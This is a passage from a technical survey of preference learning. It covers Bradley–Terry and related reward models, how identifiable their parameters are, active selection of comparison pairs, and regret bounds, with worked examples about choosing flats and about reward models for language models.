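If the noise model is too simple to describe the answers, its parameters may converge while its predictions stay wrong. A model can also be so flexible that many parameter settings predict the same pairwise answers, and the learner then needs another kind of data to distinguish them.

### When comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of a utility function. Each record has a winner, a loser and a context, such as a question to a language model. For two options y and y′ in the same context, let p(y, y′) be the share of their comparisons that y wins.

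A Bradley–Terry model fits these shares exactly if and only if every option has a positive number h such that, for every compared pair,

p(y, y′)/p(y′, y) = h(y)/h(y′).

The score of an option is then log h, so odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a person picks flat A over flat B 60% of the time, and B over a third flat, E, 60% of the time. Both odds are 1.5, so a Bradley–Terry model requires odds of 2.25 for A over E, a probability of 69%. If the person picks A over E only 40% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs.

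Developers can produce data that fit the noise model by drawing winners and losers independently, for example winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A reply that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. This score describes how the developers made the data. If the strong model writes longer replies, length will raise the score even if nobody said they preferred long replies.

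Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for this independence to judge whether a Bradley–Terry model is appropriate. They warn that data may fail the test if developers make each winning reply by editing the losing one. But independence is sufficient for the model to fit, not necessary. If a person compares random flats and answers exactly as a Bradley–Terry model predicts, winners and losers are still dependent, because a flat that beat a very good one is probably very good itself. For the converse, they prove only that some other dataset, with independent winners and losers, would have the same shares. A test for independence can therefore reject data that fit the model perfectly. Checking whether the odds multiply is more direct, though it requires repeated comparisons of the same pairs.

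### The closest Bradley–Terry model

When no scores fit, the usual training loss still has a minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one pair with true probability p and predicted probability q, the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This divergence is the average extra loss per answer from predicting q when the truth is p, and it is zero only if q = p. The training loss equals a constant plus the average divergence over the compared pairs, so frequently compared pairs get more weight.

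In the example, if the three pairs are equally common, the closest model gives A, B and E the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 10 percentage points, however many answers the learner sees. If the data contain only A against B and B against E, the closest model fits both pairs exactly, with a score gap of 0.41 in each, but it predicts 69% for A over E when the true rate is 40%. The recovered scores thus depend on which pairs the learner saw, and there are no true scores to compare them with.

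Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation with 16 options and true scores between −1 and 1. One dataset followed a Bradley–Terry model. They made the other by adding preference cycles, in which A gains wins over B, B over E, and E over A. Every option in a cycle gains as many wins as losses. The best-fitting scores depend only on each option's total wins and on how often each pair occurs, so the cycles don't change those scores, even though the answer probabilities no longer follow any Bradley–Terry model.

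| Comparisons | Score error, no cycles | Score error, cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Probability error, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

Score errors are root mean squares and probability errors are mean absolute errors. At 131,072 comparisons, the score error is no worse with cycles (the difference between 0.098 and 0.073 is within the noise of five runs), but the probability error is more than twice as large. This reverses the usual pattern, in which predictions are good but the parameters stay unknown. The scores converge to something meaningful here because Pukdee and colleagues designed the cycles to preserve them, but cycles in real answers may not do so.

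### Margin and connectivity

Even if the answers fit a Bradley–Terry model, the learner may have to predict pairs unlike those it saw. Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity they call connectivity to measure how well the compared pairs cover the test pairs. For any two candidate utility functions, they take the mean squared difference between the functions' margins on the compared pairs and divide it by the same quantity on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. If it is low, some candidates nearly agree on the compared pairs but disagree widely on the test pairs.

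For weighted sums, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the training differences, after rescaling by the covariance matrix of the test differences. Suppose size and quiet are uncorrelated, and differences in size have a standard deviation of 1 in both training and test. If the standard deviation of differences in quiet is 0.1 in training and 1 in the test, connectivity is 0.01. If it is 0.1 in both, connectivity is 1, although the weight on quiet is just as hard to recover as in the first case. Connectivity therefore measures how well the training comparisons support prediction on the test, and recovering the weights may require more informative comparisons.

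The resulting bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learner orders correctly, holds with high probability for every k > 0:

accuracy ≥ Pr(|true margin| ≥ k) − D·C/(k²λ).

Here λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C measures the flexibility of the candidates and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. To prove the result, Pukdee and colleagues use the fact that the learner orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. They allow for the learner misordering any pair with a true margin below k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs whose margin is off by k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Training limits the mean squared error on the compared pairs, and dividing that limit by λ gives a limit for the test pairs.

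Suppose the flat-hunter's test flats have independent, uniform attributes and the learned margins have a root mean square error of 0.01. The best choice of k, about 0.043, gives no guarantee for 11% of pairs and allows for mistakes on another 5%, so the guaranteed accuracy is 84%. The weights (0.717, 0.283) have exactly this margin error but order about 99% of pairs correctly. The bound's limit on the squared error also shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, than the 1/n in Zhu and colleagues' bound for weighted sums, but the slower bound covers neural networks.

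Pukdee and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied how they drew the losers. Very easy or very hard losers gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity did not ensure good accuracy, and raising it helped only when margins were large. They then trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different real dataset, using text representations from a Llama language model. They tested all four models on the same pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, which another reward model had relabelled.

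| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and it does better than both safety datasets. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity explains differences that margins do not.

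Four datasets are weak evidence for this, and the measurements don't quite match the theory. The bound uses the true margins on the test pairs, which are the same for all four models, whereas the table gives learned margins. Connectivity should also be 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs score 0.0009, less than SHP's. Sampling error across the thousands of dimensions of the text representations may explain this. UltraFeedback may have come first simply because its training pairs resemble the test pairs most.

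### Cycles in language models' choices

Real answers can contain cycles like those in the simulation. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models choose repeatedly between all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, the model had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B mostly chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

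If each item had one score and independent noise from the same distribution, then whenever A usually beat B and B usually beat C, A would beat C at least as often as in either of the other two pairings. Chawla and colleagues rejected this prediction for nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations remained when they held the question's wording and the order of the options fixed.

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each answer comes from one model chosen at random, often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. But a mixture can predict better even if the learner has not recovered its component models. For example, an equal mixture of two models with exactly opposite scores predicts 50% for every pair, as does a model of a chooser with no preferences. To distinguish this mixture from indifference, the learner needs several answers that it knows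 came from the same component, because those answers would agree with one another. Chawla and colleagues recognise that their model may not be identifiable. In tests on synthetic data, they recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

### Correlated utilities

Thurstone's model with independent noise assumes that how much a person likes one flat does not help predict how much they like another. A correlated probit model drops this assumption and draws each person's utilities from a joint Gaussian distribution, with a mean for each option and a covariance matrix that describes which options appeal to the same people.

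Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise answers never determine the covariance matrix when there are three or more options, even after fixing the origin and scale of utility. The simplest case has three flats with equal mean utility. Every pair then splits 50/50, whatever the covariances are. Suppose all variances are 1:

| Correlation between flats 1 and 2 | Every pair | Best of three: flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
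|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 50/50 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45.0% |

If flats 1 and 2 are in the same building, people who like one tend to like the other, so the two flats compete for the same people. Asking people to choose the best of three flats reveals this competition. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options predicts that each flat gets a third of the choices in both rows.

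Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise and best-of-three answers together determine all the means and covariances, up to origin and scale. With three flats, a person who prefers flat 2 to flat 3 either ranks flat 2 first or ranks the flats in the order 1, 2, 3. Subtracting the frequency of "2 is best" from that of "2 over 3" therefore gives the frequency of the ranking 1, 2, 3, and the frequencies of the other rankings follow in the same way. These frequencies determine the parameters for three options, and results from overlapping triples can be combined to cover larger sets. With only three options, best-of-three answers alone are not enough, because they give two independent frequencies for four unknowns.

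With d options, the number of answers needed to estimate every parameter to within ε grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this growth rate. The bound on this number also contains the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound is therefore much less useful for estimating how many answers are needed than for showing how that number grows with d and ε.

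Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by predicting a person's choice between two options from the same person's ranking of four others. In a simulation with equal means and strong correlations, a correlated model was right 50% of the time when trained on pairs and 79% when trained on best-of-three answers. The gains on real data were smaller. For sushi rankings, the correlated model was right 65% of the time with pairs and 68% with best-of-three answers, compared with 66% for a model without correlations. On one set of Netflix ratings, training on pairs gave 56%, while best-of-three training and the model without correlations both gave 61%. So adding parameters that pairs cannot determine can worsen predictions that depend on those parameters.

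### Utilities with different spreads

People may agree about one flat and disagree about another. A Gaussian reward model represents this by giving each option its own mean utility r and standard deviation s, with independent draws. The probability of choosing A over B is then

Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise answers leave the origin and scale of utility open here too, and that the scale now covers the standard deviations as well as the means. They remove the ambiguity with two anchor questions, which ask whether an option's utility exceeds a lower and an upper threshold. For flats, these might be "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it excellent?".

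In the table, the thresholds are 0 and 1, and all four settings predict the same answers about A against B:

| Means of A and B | Standard deviations of A and B | A over B | A is acceptable | A is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, 0.52 | 1, 1 | 55% | 75% | 38% |
| 1.38, 1.04 | 2, 2 | 55% | 75% | 58% |
| 0.69, 0.52 | 0.2, 1.4 | 55% | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 0.69, 0.52 | 1.4, 0.2 | 55% | 69% | 41% |

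The top two rows differ only in scale, which is set by convention. The ambiguity between the bottom two is more serious, because a different flat divides opinion in each. Comparisons with other flats can help distinguish these two rows if the means differ. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the standard deviations are.

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the two "yes" frequencies for an option. With thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, Fang and colleagues obtain s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁. In the top row, z₁ = 0.69 and z₂ = −0.31, so s = 1 and r = 0.69. One question isn't enough to determine both s and r, since the top two rows give the same frequency for "acceptable".

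In simulations, the two questions recovered both the means and the standard deviations. For real data, however, Fang and colleagues did not ask people the anchor questions. Instead, they took scores from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and cut them at two thresholds. When reward models were trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, anchors from the existing reward model raised accuracy on a standard test from 78.7% to 82.7%. The gain may come more from how well that model already scores replies than from better-identified standard deviations, because cutting a single score at fixed thresholds gives no direct information about how much people disagree.

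### Annotators of unknown reliability

When several people answer, some may be careless and others may consistently choose the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a trust parameter α, which multiplies the margin before the logistic function turns it into a probability. An annotator with α = 0 answers at random, and one with a negative α tends to choose the worse option.

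If the annotators' comparisons overlap sufficiently, even unlimited answers determine the utility function u only up to a change to a·u + b, with every α divided by a, where a can be negative. Suppose three annotators have α = 1, one has α = −1, and the weights are (0.7, 0.3). Reversing every sign gives three annotators with α = −1, one with α = 1, and weights of (−0.7, −0.3). In both cases, three annotators choose A over B 54% of the time and the fourth does so 46% of the time, even though the original weights favour large, quiet flats and the reversed weights favour small, noisy ones.

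Fixing the largest trust parameter at 1 in absolute value determines the scale but not the sign. Requiring non-negative weights, as Ge and colleagues do, would determine the sign, but a neural network has no such constraint. One pair with a known true order, such as C and D, where C is both larger and quieter, would also determine the sign, as would one annotator known to be reliable.

Hosseini and colleagues leave such external anchors to future work and rely on the majority. Their method starts by trusting all annotators equally and setting all rewards to zero, so the larger group determines the direction of the first steps. Over 200 simulated runs, it always found the correct sign with three reliable annotators and one contrary one, and never with one reliable annotator and three contrary ones. When it started with a large random reward instead, the rates were 36% and 62.5%, respectively.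 Hosseini and colleagues also warn that an annotator who disagrees persistently may simply have different values. The method would count the choices of someone who really prefers small flats as evidence that large ones are better.

### The strength of a preference

Error-free answers about a few separate options show how the options rank but not how far apart their utilities are. Utilities of 0.69, 0.52 and 0.47 for three flats predict the same choices as 0.69, 0.64 and 0.47. A learner can recover these gaps from noisy answers only if it assumes the right noise model.

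*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times as extra data, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. If someone chooses between the top two flats faster than between the bottom two, that favours the first set of utilities. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method ranks response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers.

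To measure recovery separately from prediction, Kaufmann and colleagues correlate the true and learned sizes of utility differences, ignoring which option has the higher utility. They could calculate this exactly only for synthetic data, where the true utilities are known. With simulated response times, their method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of the comparisons.

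## Choosing which pairs to ask about

A learner that chooses its own pairs can ask about those that most narrow the range of possible weights. If the answers contain no errors, about ten questions are enough to estimate three weights to within a distance of 0.05, regardless of which pairs ordinarily occur. With noisy answers the gain is smaller, and its size depends on what the learner already knows about the noise.

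### Halving the version space

Ge and colleagues give a procedure for error-free answers, Algorithm 1. It starts from the version space, the set of weights consistent with the answers so far, and lays perpendicular axes through it. There are m − 1 axes because the m weights sum to 1. The learner takes the axes one at a time:

1. Measure how far the version space extends along the axis, and cut it through the middle.
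2. Find a difference vector perpendicular to every weight vector on the cut. Weights on the cut make a pair with this difference tie.
3. Ask about such a pair, and keep the side of the cut that agrees with the answer.
4. Repeat until the remaining length is at most 2ε/√(m − 1), then move to the next axis.

At the end, the true weights lie in a box whose sides are each at most that length. The centre of the box is within ε of the true weights, because half the diagonal is at most √(m − 1)/2 times that length, which equals ε.

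Step 2 is easy because the weights sum to 1. The weight on size equals t when w₁ = t(w₁ + w₂), so the difference vector for that cut is (1 − t, −t). For the flat-hunter, the cuts fall at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. After six answers, the weight on size must lie between 0.688 and 0.703, a range of 0.016. With random pairs in evenly spread directions, it took about 200 answers to narrow the range to 0.018.

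Each axis starts with a length of at most √2, so it needs about log₂(√((m − 1)/2)/ε) halvings. The total number of questions is of order m log(√m/ε), which is Theorem 9. Halving the permitted distance requires one more question per axis, whereas a passive learner needs twice as many comparisons even when its pairs are well spread.

For three attributes and a distance of 0.05, the formula gives 4.3 halvings per axis, which rounds up to five questions on each of two axes. Suppose a person's weights on size, quiet and light are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and the first axis is the weight on size minus the weight on quiet. The first question compares a larger flat with one that is quieter by the same amount, and the person takes the larger one. The second question tests whether this difference in weights exceeds 0.5. It compares a flat that is larger by 0.2 with one that is quieter by 0.6 and brighter by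 0.2, and the person takes the second flat. After five answers, the difference lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Four more answers place the weight on light between 0.28 and 0.33. A fifth is unnecessary on this axis because the earlier answers ruled out weights on light above 0.75. The centre of the remaining region is about (0.49, 0.21, 0.30), which is 0.014 from the true weights.

No method could guarantee an estimate within 0.05 of the true weights with fewer than seven answers. Six yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 64 different estimates, and it takes at least 111 discs of radius 0.05 to cover the triangle of possible weights.

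Theorem 9 bounds e2 by ε, but its proof bounds the distance itself by ε. Because e2 is the distance squared, the proven bound is stronger than the stated one. If the target is e2 = 0.05, a distance of 0.22 is small enough, and five questions are sufficient.

### The options must exist

As printed, Algorithm 1 fixes one option of every pair at x = 0 and searches for a second option that differs from it by the required vector. If the raw description of a flat is its list of attributes, the first flat has 0 for size, quiet and light. Every informative difference has at least one negative entry, so the second flat would need a negative attribute, which is impossible. Placing the two flats on either side of the middle of the scale fixes this. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.6) have the difference required for the second question above.

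Ge and colleagues also assume that the learner can find an option that closely matches any required attributes. Small errors in the match add only about 36% to the number of questions, because in their proof each answer still removes at least two fifths of the remaining length instead of half.

Missing options do more harm, because a learner that chooses its questions can ask about rare pairs but not about pairs that can't occur. In the city where quieter flats are always smaller, a learner limited to real flats can find out only whether size matters more than quiet. When ratings are whole numbers, a range of weights also remains possible, whichever pairs the learner picks.

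### Repeating each question

Algorithm 2 handles noisy answers by asking every question T times. Let p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), the probability of a correct answer at the smallest margin that matters. If the majority exceeds half of the answers by more than T(p₀ − 1/2)/2, the learner treats it as an error-free answer and keeps that side of the cut. If the majority is smaller, the pair is probably close to a tie, which would put the true weights close to the cut. The learner then stops searching along that axis and uses the cut as its estimate.

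Theorem 10 gives the total number of answers as order log(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)², but this is roughly the number of times one question is repeated. The total should also include the number of different questions, which is of order m log(√m/ε).

Under logistic noise, the probability of a correct answer rises from 1/2 with a slope of 1/4 as the margin grows from zero, so p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√(m − 1)). The proof's formula then gives about 64(m − 1)/ε² repetitions per question, times a logarithm. The total number of repetitions over all questions grows like m²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. These estimates assume that a pair's margin equals the distance between the true weights and the cut. The margin can be smaller, but it is at least half that distance if the learner always uses the largest difference the attributes allow, so the count rises by at most a factor of about four.

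The number of answers needed under logistic noise is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and m, as stated in Corollary 11. But the rate of (√m/ε) log(1/δ) in its proof is wrong, because the proof uses e^(−ε/√(m−1)), which is close to 1, in place of 1/(p₀ − 1/2)². Ge and colleagues' conclusion that active learning needs fewer answers than passive maximum likelihood doesn't follow either. Maximum likelihood needs on the order of m/ε² random comparisons to reach a distance of ε if the pairs vary enough in every direction, so the bound for Algorithm 2 is worse by a factor of about m.

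With three attributes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the proof's formula gives 270,000 repetitions of each of up to ten questions, or up to 2.7 million answers. Maximum likelihood reaches the same accuracy with roughly 60,000 random pairs of flats whose attributes are independent and uniform. Some of the gap comes from conservative constants in the proof. The rest arises because Algorithm 2 uses only which option the majority chose and ignores the size of the majority.

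Algorithm 2 still has two advantages. It doesn't depend on the distribution of pairs, so the number of answers it needs doesn't rise steeply when the pairs hardly vary in some direction, as it does for maximum likelihood. It also requires much less information about the noise. A lower bound on how often people answer correctly at each margin is enough, and the noise may otherwise vary from pair to pair. For a fixed number of attributes, a passive learner that makes only the weak assumptions of maximum score estimation needs on the order of 1/ε³ answers. Algorithm 2 reduces this to about 1/ε² by choosing the questions.

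Both theorems assume that repeated answers are independent. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that a person may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case repeating the question doesn't help. If the utility function is linear, the learner can partly get around this by asking about different pairs of flats with the same difference in attributes, because only that difference matters. This helps if the person's errors come from the particular flats and not from the trade-off itself.

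### Designing questions when the noise law is known

A learner that knows the noise law can keep using maximum likelihood and choose better pairs to ask about. For the flat-hunter, asking only about the trade-off (1, −1) took less than a tenth as many answers as asking about random pairs.

Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design. For logistic noise, each answer about a difference Δ contributes F′(w*·Δ)ΔΔᵀ to the Fisher information matrix. If M is the average contribution, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights after n answers is about M⁻¹/n. There are several ways to make M⁻¹ small:

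- A-optimal design minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which amounts to minimising the expected squared error in the weights, e2.
- E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M, to help the direction the answers reveal least about.
- D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which makes the confidence region for the weights as small as possible in volume.
- G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in the predicted margin of any candidate pair.

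The first three concern the weights and the last concerns predictions, but Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimal designs coincide in linear regression. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026) proves the equivalence for a choice model that includes Bradley–Terry as its two-option case, and shows that a finite set of questions is enough. Recovery and prediction therefore lead to the same questions here, provided that prediction means estimating every margin accurately.

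If the flat-hunter's weights need not sum to 1, the D-optimal design splits the questions equally between Δ = (1, −1) and Δ = (1, 1). The second is a choice between the best and the worst possible flat. Algorithm 1 would never select it, but under logistic noise we can estimate the overall size of the weights from how often the flat-hunter makes mistakes. With this design, about 1,850 answers give a standard error of 0.05 for the weight on quiet. Reaching the same standard error with random flats, whose attributes are independent and uniform, takes about 9,900.

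Zhu and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing one question at a time. The learner asks about the pair whose difference, Δ, is least covered by past comparisons, as measured by the largest value of √(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ). Suppose past differences had a standard deviation of 1 in size and 0.1 in quiet, with no correlation. Ignoring λ, a pair that differs by 0.5 only in size scores 0.5, and one that differs by 0.5 only in quiet scores 5, so the learner asks about the second pair. This rule is essentially D-optimal design taken one step at a time.

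The rule doesn't use the answers, so the learner can plan all its questions in advance. The Fisher information depends on the unknown weights through F′. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) recommends the covariance matrix of the differences for this reason. The choice between the covariance matrix and the Fisher information hardly matters for margins between −1 and 1, where F′ only varies between 0.197 and 0.25, but it matters a lot for a very consistent person, because most of their answers are almost certain in advance.

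*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) concentrates on the pairs whose answers vary most, to find the best option in each context. Choosing pairs by this variability alone would work badly for recovering weights, because answers about two identical flats vary as much as possible but give no information about the weights.

### Questions that settle only the order

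D- and G-optimal designs agree because both are meant to estimate the size of every margin. A learner that only has to predict which option is better can skip many questions. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's margin runs from 0.2 to 1.0, and for another's from −0.1 to 0.1. The first margin is more uncertain, but its sign is clear, so the learner should ask about the second pair.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn this into a rule. For each pair, they subtract the absolute value of the estimated margin from the half-width of the confidence interval, then ask about the pair with the highest result. In the example, the results are −0.2 and 0.1.

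They prove that choosing pairs this way can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose there are d candidate pairs, each differing by 1 on a different attribute, and every weight is 1 except the last, which is ε. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its questions evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers to get every sign right, ignoring logarithms. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200. Their rule needs fewer answers because it leaves 99 of the weights only roughly known. If the goal were to estimate all 100 weights equally well, spreading the questions evenly would be about right.

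Jamieson and Nowak also try to recover a ranking rather than weights. They place n objects at known points in a d-dimensional space and assume that a person prefers whichever object is closer to an unknown ideal point. A linear utility function is the limiting case where the ideal point is very far away. Their learner takes the objects in random order and skips every comparison whose answer follows from earlier answers.

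The same idea works for the four flats A, B, C and D from the earlier sections. The learner asks about A against B, and the person's answer shows that the weight on size is above 0.545. It then asks about A against C, and the answer shows that the weight is below 0.8. Every weight between these two values gives the order C, A, B, D, so two questions are enough to settle all six pairs. The weight could still be anywhere in that range, and to narrow it further, the learner would have to ask about flats that are not on the list.

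Jamieson and Nowak's learner needs on the order of d log n questions, averaged over the possible rankings. If it chose pairs at random, it would need to ask about almost every pair. With 100 objects in two dimensions, it would need roughly 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs to have an even chance of determining the ranking. But even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the objects require at least n − 1 questions, because the learner can only divide the possible preferences by comparing existing objects.

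When repeating a question gives the same wrong answer, no method can reliably recover the whole ranking, because two rankings may differ only on a single pair and the answer for that pair may be wrong. To decide between i and j, Jamieson and Nowak's method also compares each of them with objects that may lie between the two, then takes a vote over the results. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 sonar recordings were. With recordings placed in two dimensions, the learner asked for 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings differed from the human judgements on 31% of pairs. Rankings read directly from the two-dimensional map differed on 23%, so much of the error came from the map rather than the missing answers.

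### Purchases at chosen prices

Economists who learn from purchases face a similar choice between observing and asking. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) studies a buyer who chooses the best bundle of d goods within a budget. In its statistical setting, prices and budgets come from an unknown distribution, and the learner must predict a bundle as good as the one the buyer would choose. For linear utility functions, this takes about d/ε observations, up to logarithmic factors.

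In their query setting, the learner sets the prices and budgets and must find the utility function exactly. It makes the budget so small that the buyer can afford only part of one good. The buyer picks the good with the most utility per unit of money. Suppose two goods have values 0.7 and 0.3, and the first costs 1. The buyer switches to the second when its price falls below 3/7. The learner finds this price by repeatedly halving the range of prices, as Algorithm 1 does with the range of weights.

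Balcan and colleagues can get an exact answer because they assume that each value is a fraction that can be written with at most n bits. After on the order of n purchases, only one possible ratio remains, so d goods take on the order of nd purchases. The same approach would work for the weights on a flat's features. If the learner knew that the weight on size was a whole number of hundredths, seven error-free comparisons would identify it.

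The d/ε bound is for predicting purchases from passive observations, and the nd bound is for recovering the utility function through active queries, so they don't compare passive and active ways of learning the same thing. Balcan and colleagues do not show that the utility function can be recovered from purchases at arbitrary prices, and in general it can't be. For example, if the second good always costs more than the first, we can't tell from purchases whether the buyer values it at 0.3 or 0.2.

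How much each answer reveals also matters. Some goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A single purchase on a small budget shows all the proportions, and therefore the whole utility function. For utility functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, where the buyer takes some of every good, two purchases are enough. A purchase can reveal more than a comparison between two flats because it gives a quantity for every good, while the comparison gives one bit.

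### Made-up pairs and real ones

People can judge a flat that exists only as a description, and surveys already ask about invented hospitals and screening tests. Replies from a language model are harder to invent. A reward model's attributes are typically numbers that a neural network computes from the text, so the learner would have to write two replies whose numbers differ by a specified vector, and there may be no readable text that meets this requirement.

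Ge and colleagues acknowledge the objection that artificial questions are "uninterpretable", but reply that researchers have generated informative artificial examples for text classification and that the savings in annotation may justify some practical tricks. This is fairly weak support, because an example for a classifier only has to be informative, whereas Algorithm 1 needs a particular difference in every attribute at once. The questions also get harder to answer as the search proceeds. In the example with three attributes, the last question has a margin of at most about 0.04, even with the largest difference that fits the scale.

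They mention a second objection, that learning without reference to a distribution may generalise poorly. This is not a serious problem if the utility function is linear, because accurate weights then order all pairs correctly except near ties. It is more serious if linearity is only an approximation. A passive learner can then at least look for the weights that work best on the flats people actually see, while an active learner gets weights that fit whichever flats it generated for its questions.

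A compromise is to collect many real options and choose only which of them to compare. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first gathers a batch of recorded behaviour, then uses D-optimal design to select the pairs to show a person. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same method to language models by treating the final layer of a reward model as a linear utility function. The method favours pairs that differ in many directions without being too easy to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that such methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

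*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many replies per prompt and paying for judgements of only the most informative pairs, because generating replies costs far less than having people judge them. Its criterion counts errors in the weights more heavily in directions that affect the final policy more, so it optimizes neither prediction nor equal accuracy in all weights. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 replies each, the policy's shortfall from the best possible was 4% to 44% smaller than with a D-optimal method designed for ranking. Concentrating on the original model's most frequent replies worked badly.

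They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of a set of 160,800 real comparisons. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the model's replies more often when the half was chosen by their criterion than when it was chosen arbitrarily. The same was true when they used 60% of the comparisons.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a rule that selects pairs by the model's uncertainty and then by the estimated difference in reward, using the same number of judgements for each. It was hard to do better than random selection with this rule. This may be because a strong current model's replies already vary enough for random pairs to cover most of what matters. In that case a selection rule can add little, just as Algorithm 2 gains nothing over maximum likelihood when random flats already vary in every direction.

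## Picking the best option with a learned utility function

A program that picks the best flat from a large set needs accurate learned utilities for only a few flats, but it can't know in advance which ones. Suppose x* is the flat the person would like best, and the program picks x̂, the flat with the highest learned utility. The regret is the true margin between them, w*·(x* − x̂). Since the learned weights rate x̂ at least as highly as x*, ŵ·(x* − x̂) is at most zero, and so

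regret ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(x* − x̂).

The regret is therefore at most the error in the learned margin between the best flat and the chosen flat. Errors in the other margins do not add to the regret.

The prediction error e1 is a poor guide to regret. Flats A, B, C and D form six pairs, and equal weights misorder one of them, A and B, so e1 is 17%. The regret is still zero, because C has the highest utility under both the equal weights and the true ones. When each option has its own score, e1 can also be low while the regret is high. Suppose the learned scores put 1,000 flats in the right order, except that the worst flat comes first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs (0.2%) are in the wrong order, but the program picks the worst flat.

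### One misleading answer

In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues construct a similar failure for a linear utility function fitted by maximum likelihood. A person chooses among four options with three attributes, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Weights may be negative here, but they must sum to zero, and the weight vector must have a length of at most 2. The data are n − 1 comparisons of option 1 with option 2 and a single comparison of option 2 with option 3, so they include no comparisons with option 4.

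| Option | Attributes | True utility | Learned utility after a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Options 1 and 2 differ only in the second attribute, so comparing them determines the second weight. With n = 10,000, the standard error of that weight is about 0.02. The first weight depends only on the single comparison of options 2 and 3. Option 3's true utility is 1 higher than option 2's, but under the Bradley–Terry model the person still picks option 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If that happens, a larger first weight always makes the answer more probable, so maximum likelihood sets the weight to 1.36, the largest value the length limit allows.

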